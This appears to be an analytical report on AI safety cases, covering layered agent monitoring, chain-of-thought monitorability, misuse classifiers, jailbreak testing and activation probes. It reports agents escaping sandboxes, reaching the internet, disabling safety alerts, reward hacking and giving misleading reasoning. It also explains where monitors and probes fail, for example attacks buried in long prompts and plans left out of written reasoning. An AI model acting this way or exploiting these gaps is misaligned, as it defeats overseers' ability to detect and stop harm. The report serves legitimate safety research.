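Layer 3 applies to sensitive work, including evaluations, reinforcement learning and internal Codex use. It compares the agent's transcript with network logs and other records from outside the conversation before deciding whether to alert a person. For other work, the Layer 2 security investigator can alert people directly. The outside records are valuable because the agent does not write them. An agent can leave a plan out of its chain of thought, but its connection to an external server should still appear in the network log if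 the agent cannot alter the log.

High-priority security alerts usually reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes, and some critical alerts also pause the work automatically. Under the August rules, staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false. In October, OpenAI was still building a safeguard to pause it automatically if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. IT之家 describes a "Control Room" that stops further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order. It works through the shared infrastructure that runs the models, so each research team does not have to build its own off switch.

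Because of false alarms, OpenAI provides the fast response around the clock only for frontier training. It limits alerts from other traffic to working hours and has switched them off for internal Codex use. An alert at 6 p.m. on a Friday might therefore wait 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday, unless it is one of those that pause the work automatically. The working-hours limit seems to apply to evaluations, where the July incident began.

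### What the monitors cover

OpenAI and Anthropic both watch their own use of their models more closely than their customers' use.

| Setting | OpenAI, October 2026 | Anthropic, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Every reinforcement learning run, for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra | Live classifier in higher-risk environments, some of which remain paused |
| Evaluations | Every evaluation, for the same models | Live classifier in internal cybersecurity evaluations |
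| Internal work | All Codex traffic | Offline monitoring of most agent use |
| External use | Some tool use, for models above the Critical cybersecurity threshold | Live misuse classifiers, and checks on actions in Claude Code's auto mode |

OpenAI also monitors most work by models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. This partial coverage is hard to use in a safety case, because the remaining work may be unmonitored for a reason that also makes it riskier, such as an unusual technical set-up.

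A claim of full monitoring coverage needs testing. METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's internal monitoring over three weeks in July and August. Diario TI reports that they found about 10% of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. They tested the system before its expansion, so the figure does not describe the October system. But a developer that had assumed full coverage would have overstated its protection, and improving the monitor's recall would not have corrected the error.

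Agents can also reduce monitoring coverage themselves. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents weakened internal monitoring during ordinary coding work, and that the company had no satisfying explanation. A safety case therefore needs regular evidence that the monitor is still running, from a check the agents cannot change.

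When customers use models above OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, OpenAI monitors the models' tool use. It does not routinely pass flagged cases to its own human reviewers. Where the product allows it, the system can pause a conversation and show the user what it found, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. For requests from customers' own software, the monitoring covers tool use through OpenAI's Responses interface but not requests made through Chat Completions. OpenAI also keeps its promises to some customers not to retain their data, which can leave the monitor with less context.

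These concessions to privacy are sensible, but they mean that evidence from internal monitoring transfers poorly to external use. Inside OpenAI, investigators can compare a transcript with the company's network logs and call a colleague. When an agent runs on a customer's systems, the customer presumably owns the logs and decides how to respond. A safety case for external deployment would need its own figures for recall and delay.

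### Anthropic's offline and live monitoring

Anthropic's offline monitoring reviews transcripts after the agent has acted. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic extended it to most internal use of its frontier agents. An automated system also reviews changes to Anthropic's infrastructure code before they take effect. Because it examines the code itself, it can stop a harmful change even if the agent did not reveal its intentions. Anthropic has not said how often this system catches deliberately hidden flaws, which matter most for sabotage.

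Anthropic's weak point, like OpenAI's, was the monitoring of evaluations. It monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but generally it ran automated reviews afterwards, on only a sample of transcripts. It has since added a classifier to block escape attempts, which also checks for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action, it ends the task and alerts a person.

Live blocking removes most of the delay, but the classifier has to work without the rest of the transcript, and each false alarm interrupts legitimate work. An offline monitor can examine the whole transcript and its false alarms are less disruptive, but by then the action has happened.

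Detection can be slower during training than during deployment, because the developer can go back to an earlier version of the model. Going back would not undo a leak or an attack on another company. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The company took this as a sign of reward hacking, discarded three days of training and changed the tasks. OpenAI also tracks how often its monitors flag misaligned behaviour at each stage of a training run, to spot new behaviour as it emerges.

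### How much the layers catch

OpenAI has not published detection rates for its layers, but invented figures show how they interact. Suppose that 1,000 harmful events enter Layer 0, that the probes flag 90% of them, and that the Layer 1 reviewer catches 80% of the harmful events it sees. The probes send on 900 events, and the reviewer catches 720. Of the 100 that the probes miss, the random 5% sample picks up about five, and the reviewer catches four. The overall detection rate is

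0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.80 = 72.4%.

Without the sample it would be 72%, so the sample does almost nothing to catch more harm. It is useful because it measures what the probes miss. The reviewer finds about 4% of the missed events (0.05 × 0.80), so if it finds four, the probes probably missed about

4 / 0.04 = 100.

The estimate works only for misbehaviour that is fairly common. If there were ten harmful events in total, the probes would miss about one, and the sample would have only a 4% chance of revealing it. The estimate also depends on knowing the reviewer's recall. If the reviewer and the probes miss the same kind of event, the sample will show no missed events of that kind, however many there are.

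The work that skips the probes is better protected in this example because the reviewer checks all of it and catches 80%, but OpenAI has to run the more expensive reviewer on all of that work.

A developer can measure the whole chain more directly by planting known harmful transcripts in the traffic and counting how many produce an alert. If 240 of 300 randomly chosen transcripts produced one, recall on that kind of event would be 80%, plus or minus about 4.5 percentage points. OpenAI already tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. It reports that monitors built on its GPT-5.6 Sol model caught significantly more than those built on two sibling models, Terra and Luna, partly because it had optimised the monitoring instructions for Sol. Diario TI points out that OpenAI gives no detection rates. In its 2025 pilot, Anthropic reported a 50% detection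 rate on subtle artificial attacks.

### Rare events and false alarms

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% sounds low. But suppose that 10 million transcripts contain 10 serious events. The monitor then produces about

10,000,000 × 0.001 = 10,000

false alarms. With a recall of 80%, it also flags eight of the real events, so only about one alarm in 1,250 is real. A person who spent ten minutes on each would need nearly 1,700 hours to check them all.

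Later layers exist largely to reduce the number of alarms that staff must check. If an investigating agent dismissed 99% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the real ones, staff would see about 100 false alarms and seven real ones. They could check those in a few days, but they would miss one of the eight events that the monitor had found.

OpenAI's early figures suggest that the number of alerts was manageable. Blockchain News' *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (2026) reports that the system analysed tens of millions of runs by internal coding agents in five months. About 1,000 conversations, or at most about one run in 10,000, triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests. None triggered the highest level. But these figures are little evidence of the monitor's recall, because a monitor that missed nearly everything would also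 raise few alerts.

The same caution applies to rates of misbehaviour that developers derive from monitoring. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the system card for Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic's offline monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses and making unauthorised data transfers in fewer than 0.0002%. If the monitor caught half of these transfers and raised no false alarms, the true rate would be twice the flagged rate. The monitoring found no sandbagging, but this is weak reassurance because sandbagging looks like an honest failure.

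Even when automated detection works, people can miss a real alarm among the false ones, as happened at Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated monitors' flags on training environments as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use for longer. At OpenAI in June, on-call staff advised that an evaluation in which agents were moving around the network did not need to stop.

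### What the monitors have caught

OpenAI's most prominent result comes from running recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident through its current monitors. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox. In the actual incident, the agents breached Hugging Face's systems more than 30 hours after that point. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* quotes OpenAI as saying that staff would have had time to interrupt the agents before they accessed external services.

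The replay is fairly strong evidence about delay. If staff had taken a further 30 minutes to assess the alert and then used the 35-second stop control, the agents would have run for about an hour after their escape, leaving 29 hours to spare. The replay is much weaker evidence about recall, because OpenAI had expanded the system in response to this incident and its designers knew what it should catch. Recorded agents also cannot change their behaviour to avoid a monitor. Nobody has published an independent validation.

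A real incident in September is better evidence because nobody knew about it in advance. A model in training used DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to get online from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused its frontier reinforcement learning to strengthen containment. The model had already gained limited internet access, so the monitoring cut that access short but did not prevent it.

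One success is compatible with a wide range of recall rates, since even a monitor that catches only 5% of such events has a one-in-twenty chance of catching a single one. OpenAI has published some measurements of how fast its system works, but there is no public measurement of its recall.

Anthropic has published results from searching old transcripts. Its first search missed the January incident because it left out a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic then ran a wider search of about 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%) for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The wider search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious.

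Four incidents are too few to measure recall well. A search that catches 47% of incidents would find all four about 5% of the time, so the result is compatible with a search that misses about half of incidents. The four were also similar, since all came from tests by the same partner with internet access left open by mistake. The first stage could have filtered out an incident that left no trace of internet access. The first search also shows that the choice of which transcripts to examine can matter as much as how well they are examined.

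The earliest incident known in the summer had gone undetected for about three months, according to Rep. Casar's office. The January incident took about seven months to come to light. Anthropic acknowledged in July that live monitoring of the evaluation logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner. A search after the event can support a claim about how much harm has occurred, but it does little to protect against the next attack.

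Anthropic also tested its monitors on the incidents. It says the new live blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour. The cybersecurity classifiers it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents, but such classifiers were deliberately off in those evaluations. The auto-mode classifiers in products such as Claude Code, which block dangerous autonomous actions, would have stopped two of the three.

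The new offline monitors that read the chain of thought caught the other incidents but missed the Mythos 5 incident, which Anthropic considers the most worrying. The monitor treated the model's claim that its environment was a simulation as true, so it found no real harm. Network logs would have given an investigator evidence that did not depend on the model's account. Casar's office had asked Anthropic about evidence from outside the transcripts for much the same reason.

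### The argument from chain of thought

Much of this monitoring relies on agents writing down their reasoning. OpenAI already uses chain-of-thought monitoring to find reward hacking and other misbehaviour, and describes it as a practical safeguard in use today. A stronger safety argument would be that a harmful plan cannot get past the monitor. That argument has two premises:

1. The model cannot carry out the harm without reasoning about it in writing.
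2. If the model writes the harmful reasoning, the monitor will notice.

Suppose that a model could carry out 10% of harmful plans without writing them down, and that the monitor notices 90% of the plans it does write down. The share that escapes is

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 19%.

Even a perfect monitor would reduce this only to 10%, because it cannot read what the model did not write. Better monitors help only with the second premise.

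The first premise is most plausible for long and difficult plans, as Anthropic's tests of covert capabilities and the METR researcher's reliance on written notes both suggest. But a model may be able to leak a document or do a slightly worse job without any written planning, so the argument gives little assurance against these simple harms.

The second premise can fail because the model omits its intentions or describes them misleadingly, or because the monitor misjudges an honest account. Claude Opus 4 succeeded on SHADE-Arena only when the monitor could not read its reasoning, which shows how much depends on this premise. In the Mythos 5 incident, the model's reasoning was misleading, whether or not the model believed what it wrote.

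Monitorability, how reliably a monitor can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, can be measured. OpenAI's paper *Monitoring Monitorability* multiplies the share of bad behaviour that a monitor catches by the share of acceptable behaviour that it correctly passes:

score = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that flags everything scores zero. With GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor, agents that reasoned for longer tended to be easier to monitor. A developer may therefore be able to make an agent somewhat easier to monitor by having it reason for longer, which uses more computing power.

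The score works better for comparing models than for judging whether a monitor is practical. A monitor with 95% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate scores about 0.90, while one with 80% recall and a 0.1% false-alarm rate scores about 0.80. On 10 million transcripts, the higher-scoring monitor would raise about 500,000 false alarms and the other about 10,000.

### Falling monitorability

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than earlier models. The post *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the company's warning that if future generations decline in the same way, it would probably soon have "significantly reduced confidence" in detecting many forms of misbehaviour with its current systems. OpenAI links the decline to its models' greater control over what their chain of thought reveals. It is studying whether it can reverse the trend, how to defend against misbehaviour that needs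 no written reasoning, and whether monitoring activations could partly replace chain-of-thought monitoring.

These findings count against both premises. A model that controls what it writes can leave a plan out of its written reasoning, and it has less to omit if it needs less of that reasoning to do the task. Astra's reasoning may still be useful to a monitor, and OpenAI's layered system still relies on it. But a developer can no longer assume that a recall figure measured on one model holds for its successor, even if the monitor stays the same.

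Training can also damage monitorability if a model learns to hide incriminating reasoning while continuing the misconduct. OpenAI has seen agents do this, so it keeps its monitors separate from the reward. When a training sample sets off an alarm, the company leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the sample in training. However, the model may then still earn reward for the misbehaviour that the monitor found. OpenAI's September guidelines address this by repairing the tasks and by having graders penalise cheating without seeing the chain of thought.

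Keeping the reasoning hidden from graders is difficult. Anthropic tries to avoid training on the chain of thought, but found in spring 2026 that a fraction of its runs had accidentally done so. It traced the fault to several misconfigurations in the software that runs its training tasks, and added technical barriers when it rebuilt that software. Nobody outside the company can tell how much the exposure changed the models' reasoning. A safety case that relies on the second premise should therefore include records of what the graders could see, as well as scores from tests of the finished model.

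OpenAI's November policy partly ties a model's progress to its monitorability. The company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, and asks at each stage whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. A stricter rule would set a minimum monitorability score for each level of capability. If a model scored below the minimum, the developer would have to hold it back or reduce its access until the harm it could do unnoticed was acceptable.

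A minimum score would make the decision easier for outsiders to check, but it would also make the measurement a target. A model that can distinguish the test from deployment might reveal more of its reasoning in the test, and pass with a score that overstates how well the monitor can follow it in deployment. The developer would need to compare the score with detections in real traffic, where serious events are rare and each one adds only a little evidence.

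## Safeguards against misuse by users

The monitors described so far mostly look for misbehaviour by the model. A model can also cause harm while doing what its user asks, if the user wants to make a weapon or break into a company's network. Evidence that the model is honest and has no hidden aims does little to rule this out, so a safety case needs a separate argument about misuse.

Because the adversaries are people, a developer can pay skilled testers to attack its safeguards much as real attackers would. A public service also handles huge numbers of ordinary requests, so the developer can count how often its safeguards get in the way of legitimate users. But attackers learn from failed attempts and share what works. Successful attacks may also go undetected, so real traffic provides much better evidence about wrongful refusals than about missed attacks.

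*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, applies the inability and control arguments to misuse. For biology, some developers can no longer argue inability. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic already treats several Claude models as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. A safety case for a model at this level, which Anthropic calls CB-1, depends on the model's safeguards.

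### What runs on public models

Refusal training trains a model to turn down harmful requests. Users can get round it with jailbreaks, prompts that defeat the model's safeguards, so developers add classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described Anthropic's first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. One classifier screened the request and another screened the answer as the model wrote it. They trained both on artificial examples generated from a list of permitted and forbidden content. OpenAI has described a two-step biology filter in which a fast classifier picks out anything related to biology, and then a classifier that is more expensive to run examines it.

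Anthropic also sells one model under different access rules, in two configurations called Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 has the stricter safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when Fable 5's biology classifier flags a request, the system passes it to Opus 5, a less capable model. The system does the same with hacking requests that its cybersecurity classifiers flag. A false alarm therefore inconveniences the user less than a refusal would, because the user still gets an answer. But the safety case must now include an inability claim, that Opus 5 is not capable enough to do the harm itself.

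Professionals can apply to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program for access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. This makes the identity check critical, because an impostor who passes it faces weaker classifiers.

Account enforcement deals with users who repeatedly attempt misuse. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyber operations, fraud and biological misuse. According to a news report carried by WDBO (2026), some users had attempted research that could have led to biological weapons. Only one case involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, and it was illicit distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). The safeguards on those models may have kept attackers away, but attackers may also have preferred other models, or Anthropic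 may have missed them.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts models into tiers by how much they could help an attacker. In the second tier for cybersecurity, for example, a model removes bottlenecks that keep small groups from scaling up their operations. OpenAI records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions could invalidate that reasoning. The framework lists classifiers, human review and investigations among the ways to find problems after launch, but gives no figures for how well they work.

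Account bans and identity checks are therefore in use but, as far as published evidence goes, unmeasured. Classifiers are the exception.

### How well the classifiers work

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of Anthropic's classifiers. Testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a weakness as serious if a single attack drew answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

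| Version | Computing cost (oldest = 100) | Serious weaknesses | Test attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the answer together with the request | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| A cheap first stage, with a stronger second stage for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
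| The same, with a probe as the first stage | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The results on cost and refusals are strong. Anthropic ran the final version alongside real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from 1 December 2025. It refused 0.05% of requests, and some of those refusals would be correct, so the rate of wrongful refusals was at most 0.05%. The system that Sharma and colleagues first published refused 0.38% of real traffic and added 23% to computing costs.

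Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found one serious weakness, which took 30 hours to discover. No attack worked on all eight questions. The rate of serious weaknesses per attempt was the lowest of the four versions, but one weakness is too few for a firm comparison. If the final version were only as secure as the two-stage version above it in the table, the expected number of weaknesses in 198,000 attempts would be about 1.7, and the chance of finding one or none would be about 48%. Even at the oldest version's rate, that chance would be about 12%. These estimates treat attempts as independent, which is crude because testers build on what they learn. The study gives good evidence that the final version uses far less compute than the others, no clear sign that it is less secure, and only weak evidence that it is more secure.

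Test results also depend on who does the testing. Cunningham and colleagues report that nobody in their paid bounty programme found an attack on the two-stage version that worked on all the questions at full strength. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work on most questions in a field, but they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. A bounty result is therefore evidence about people like those who took part, working for about as long as they did.

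An attack that gets past safeguards may also make the model less capable. On a difficult science test, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of questions correctly in normal use, but only 32.3% and 49% under two attacks of a kind that had bypassed older classifiers. A developer could count this loss as extra protection, but the gap between the two results suggests that someone could design an attack that preserves more of the model's ability.

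Less public evidence is available for Fable 5. Anthropic launched it with almost all biology requests blocked, so that people in other fields could use it while the company refined the classifier. An update in August reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's own testing, though requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. Without the fallback rate before the update, a reader cannot tell how many legitimate requests the classifier still diverts. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research requests, but a safety case would need the percentage it catches of each.

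### Eleven months without classifiers

A classifier protects only the traffic that passes through it. According to The Next Web, the biological and chemical section of Anthropic's August Risk Report discloses that between May 2025 and April 2026 the company's blocking classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking and logging of flagged content.

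Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even people at the CB-1 level. Anthropic acknowledges that one of these vendors could probably have hired a malicious person, for instance as a red-teamer.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message that people had sent. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring about ordinary contractors, but less so about someone hired as a red-teamer, whose harmful requests would have looked like part of the job. If one of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had been real misuse, staff would have had only about an 8% chance of reading it (30 / 378).

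A few contractors also exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these models included Mythos Preview without its blocking biology classifiers. Anthropic learned of the misuse from an outside tip and contained the misuse within 90 minutes.

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the classifier gap increased real-world risk, but says the discovery makes other unknown gaps more likely. Its February report had not considered the feedback platforms, so the company revised its February rating for weapons risk from very low to low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), from ai.rud.is, lists weapons risk as one of two threat models, out of four, whose rating rose. According to a story republished by Webull, Anthropic's August report rates the risks from known and novel weapons both as low, with substantial uncertainty about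 novel ones.

The rating for novel weapons also depends on how Anthropic defines its higher threshold, CB-2. The threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" people make novel weapons, but now covers models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give significant uplift to the relevant people but do not meet the new definition. thezvi considers substitution a reasonable main scenario but worries that Anthropic will look only at that scenario. MCNAIR wants third parties to help develop new CB-2 tests and carry out their own risk assessments. thezvi also finds it odd that cyber misuse is not among the report's core threats.

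### A safety case for misuse, premise by premise

Refusal rates and weakness counts do not by themselves show how much harm a model will do. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, set out a way to connect them, for a hypothetical developer whose model could help novices cause a large-scale disaster. A novice here has little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer wants to show that the model does not raise the risk above a threshold, and needs five premises:

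1. The model could raise the risk that far only by helping novices along one identified route to harm.
2. If the risk starts rising towards the threshold, the developer will correct the deployment within a month.
3. The developer's tests put an upper bound on the risk over the coming month.
4. That bound is below the threshold.
5. The safeguards stay in place and keep working for as long as the model is in service.

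The third premise takes most of the work. Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need. Testers try to get the model to fulfil them, in any order, with at least the money, tools and information that a novice would have. The developer pays them for success and makes sure they have no stake in the model's release. Testers who do something that would get an account banned keep the account, but the developer adds the time it would take to get a new one, as measured by a separate team. This produces a curve relating hours spent evading safeguards to requests fulfilled.

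The developer then estimates the expected harm per year:

annual harm = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the expected damage from a success, *f(t)* describes how much time people are willing to spend, and *p(t)* is the chance of success after time *t*. Safeguards act on *p(t)* by making progress slower. Suppose a novice can make *Q* requests per unit of time, and evading safeguards for *r* requests takes an extra time *E(r)*. Then

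p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unsafeguarded(r/Q).

The novice takes longer to reach the same chance of success as before, and may give up first. To find how much annual harm the safeguarded model adds, the developer calculates the annual harm with it and subtracts the annual harm with no model.

Testing continues after release, and testers watch for jailbreaks that other people publish or sell. If the estimate rises towards the threshold, the developer strengthens the safeguards or restricts access.

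### An illustrative calculation

In this invented example, 100 people a year attempt a particular attack. Eighty are willing to spend one month on it, and twenty are willing to spend six. Evading the safeguards takes five months of work.

| Situation | Chance of success, one month | Chance of success, six months | Successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model available | 0% | 0.5% | 0.1 |
| Model without safeguards | 1% | 10% | 2.8 |
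| Model with safeguards | 0% | 1% | 0.2 |

The safeguards stop the impatient people completely. The patient ones spend five months evading them and have one month left for the attack, so their chance of success falls to 1%. The model adds 2.7 successful attacks a year without safeguards and 0.1 with them.

Now suppose that twice a year someone publishes a jailbreak that makes the safeguards useless until the developer fixes it, which takes a month. The expected number of successes is

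(2/12) × 2.8 + (10/12) × 0.2 ≈ 0.63 per year.

If each fix takes two months instead, it is

(4/12) × 2.8 + (8/12) × 0.2 ≈ 1.07 per year.

The model now adds about 0.97 successes a year instead of 0.53. A developer with a threshold of 0.6 would pass at 0.53 and fail at 0.97, with the same classifiers and the same test scores. In this example, most of the risk comes from the months when the safeguards are down, so halving the time to a fix helps as much as halving the number of jailbreaks.

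The calculation assumes that the risk jumps as soon as a jailbreak appears, which is too pessimistic for a slow project such as making a weapon. When Clymer and colleagues simulated a complete failure of the safeguards, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, which would leave time for a fix that takes one month or even two. No realistic fix would be fast enough to stop a cyberattack that needs a few requests and an afternoon. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast harms as an open problem, and they call their model a toy with highly uncertain parameters.

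### Which premises have evidence

A developer cannot use the published measurements directly in this model. A tester needed 30 hours to find a serious weakness in Anthropic's final version, but that figure is not an estimate of *E(r)* for a novice, who may be less skilled, get banned or need far more than eight answers. The novice might also copy a jailbreak from someone else in minutes.

The first premise is doubtful for the newest models. Anthropic warns of sophisticated actors who disguise dangerous work as ordinary research, and points to states that probably maintain weapons programmes. A safety case built around novices does not cover either group. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios, which makes it hard to argue that only one route matters.

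The second premise measures time from when the developer identifies the problem, but attackers can exploit the weakness for as long as it is open. Anthropic's response to the stolen access key took 90 minutes, but the route had been open for several weeks. The month in the calculation above therefore has to include the time it takes the developer to notice the problem.

The third premise assumes, among other things, that the model behaves the same way in tests as in deployment. Evaluation awareness is less of a problem here than in a safety case about misalignment. Clymer and colleagues argue that a model's hidden aims would be unlikely to include helping a novice cause a disaster, and that models of the time could not fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. Newer models are good at recognising tests, which weakens the second reason but leaves the first mostly intact.

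The example case's evidence for the fifth premise is the developer's own commitments and the observation that no outsider seems likely to have both the ability and the motivation to remove the safeguards. At Anthropic, however, an internal setting switched the safeguards off. The developer could support this premise with little effort by regularly sending harmless test requests through every route to the model, including contractor platforms, and checking that they trigger the classifier.

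### When the weights are public

Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can run it on their own machines. The developer can still put classifiers on its own service, but someone running a private copy does not have to use them and has no account for the developer to ban. They can also retrain the copy to weaken its refusals. In the calculation, *E(r)* falls to nearly zero and the expected number of successes returns to 2.8 a year.

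The fifth premise no longer holds once a model's weights are released. Neither does the second, because a developer who later discovers a danger cannot correct the copies that other people have. A stolen model creates the same problem, though fewer people may have a copy.

The developer then needs a different argument. It could show that the model lacks the dangerous ability even after determined retraining, which is an inability case and doesn't rely on safeguards. It might try to filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data or erase it after training (unlearning). Clymer and colleagues describe the effectiveness of filtering as an open question and existing unlearning methods as fragile.

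A developer could also argue that society can withstand the misuse, for example because the same models help defenders find and repair flaws in critical software. Clymer and colleagues leave this argument out of their safety case, but their model could include it, since better defences would reduce the chance of success or the damage from each success. The developer would have to show that the defences will be ready before attackers can use the model.

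An open release also changes the risk calculation for other developers. If a freely available model already allows 2.8 successes a year, a safeguarded model of similar ability adds almost nothing to the risk, and its developer could truthfully report an uplift near zero. The safeguards would still work as designed but would prevent very little harm, because an attacker they blocked could use the open model instead.

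## Interpretability evidence already in use

Most of the tests and monitors described so far judge a model by what it writes and does, and a model can make both look harmless. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal computation, is attractive in a safety case mainly because a model's activations may reveal something its text leaves out.

Developers use interpretability to check a deployed model's activations for patterns they already consider worrying, to investigate a model before release for problems nobody has identified yet, and to look for the causes of incidents. Checks on a deployed model have to use little enough compute to run on nearly everything, while an investigation before release can take weeks and concentrate on a few hundred transcripts. Developers have published good measurements only for deployed checks aimed at misuse.

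### How a probe works

A language model processes text token by token. At each of its layers, every token has an activation vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. A linear probe turns this vector into a probability:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here *h* is the activation vector, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a constant. The term w·h means that the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The function sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that there are only two activations, h = (1.5, 0.5), and that the probe has w = (2, −1) and b = −1. The total is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and

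p = 1 / (1 + e^−1.5) ≈ 0.82.

To train a probe, researchers label texts as harmful or harmless, run them through the model and record the activations at a chosen layer. They then adjust *w* and *b*, but not the model itself, to reduce the total error. Each harmful text adds −log(p) to this total and each harmless one adds −log(1 − p), so confident mistakes add the most.

The developer also has to choose a threshold above which the probe raises a flag. OpenAI accepts many false alarms from its probes because an AI reviewer checks what they flag. For Google DeepMind's Gemini models, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) instead picked the threshold that gave the lowest weighted error on a separate set of examples, as described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They gave false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and false alarms on legitimate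 security questions a weight of 2. Real attacks are rare, so a probe that often interrupted ordinary users would be unusable.

Probes need little extra computation because the model already computes the activations they read. If the activation vector has 5,000 entries, a linear probe adds about 5,000 multiplications per token to the roughly 10 billion performed by a model that uses 10 billion parameters for each token. Having a second model of similar ability read everything could double the cost of the service.

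### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to classify because they closely resemble requests from people defending their own systems. The researchers tested the probes on inputs that differed from the training examples in length, format or style, and compared them with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to classify the same inputs.

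| Measure | Linear probe, averaged over tokens | Google's selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on short ordinary prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on very long ordinary prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
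| Attacks using known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks disguised in newly written stories missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The simple probe failed on long prompts because it averages its scores over all the tokens. Suppose that an attack consists of 100 tokens that score +10 each and that every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the average is

(100 × 10 − 100) / 200 = 4.5,

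and the probe flags it. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, about the length Google used, the average is

(100 × 10 − 899,900) / 900,000 ≈ −1.0,

and the probe passes the same request as harmless. An attacker could exploit this by pasting in a large amount of unrelated code.

Using the highest score instead of the average solves this problem, but one of 900,000 harmless tokens may well score high by chance. One probe of this kind caught every attack in long prompts but also flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts. The probe that Google selected for further work takes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and then uses the highest. Training a probe directly on long prompts also worked, but it required 22 times the computing resources.

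The selected probe had an overall weighted error of 2.64%, against 2.04% for Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The paper claims in places that its best probes outperform the language models, but in its main table of results both Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than every probe. Elsewhere the paper calls the performance "comparable", which is fairer. The overall error is also a poor guide to safety. The averaged linear probe missed nearly every attack in a long prompt, yet its overall error was only 6.18% because the weighting puts so much emphasis on ordinary traffic.

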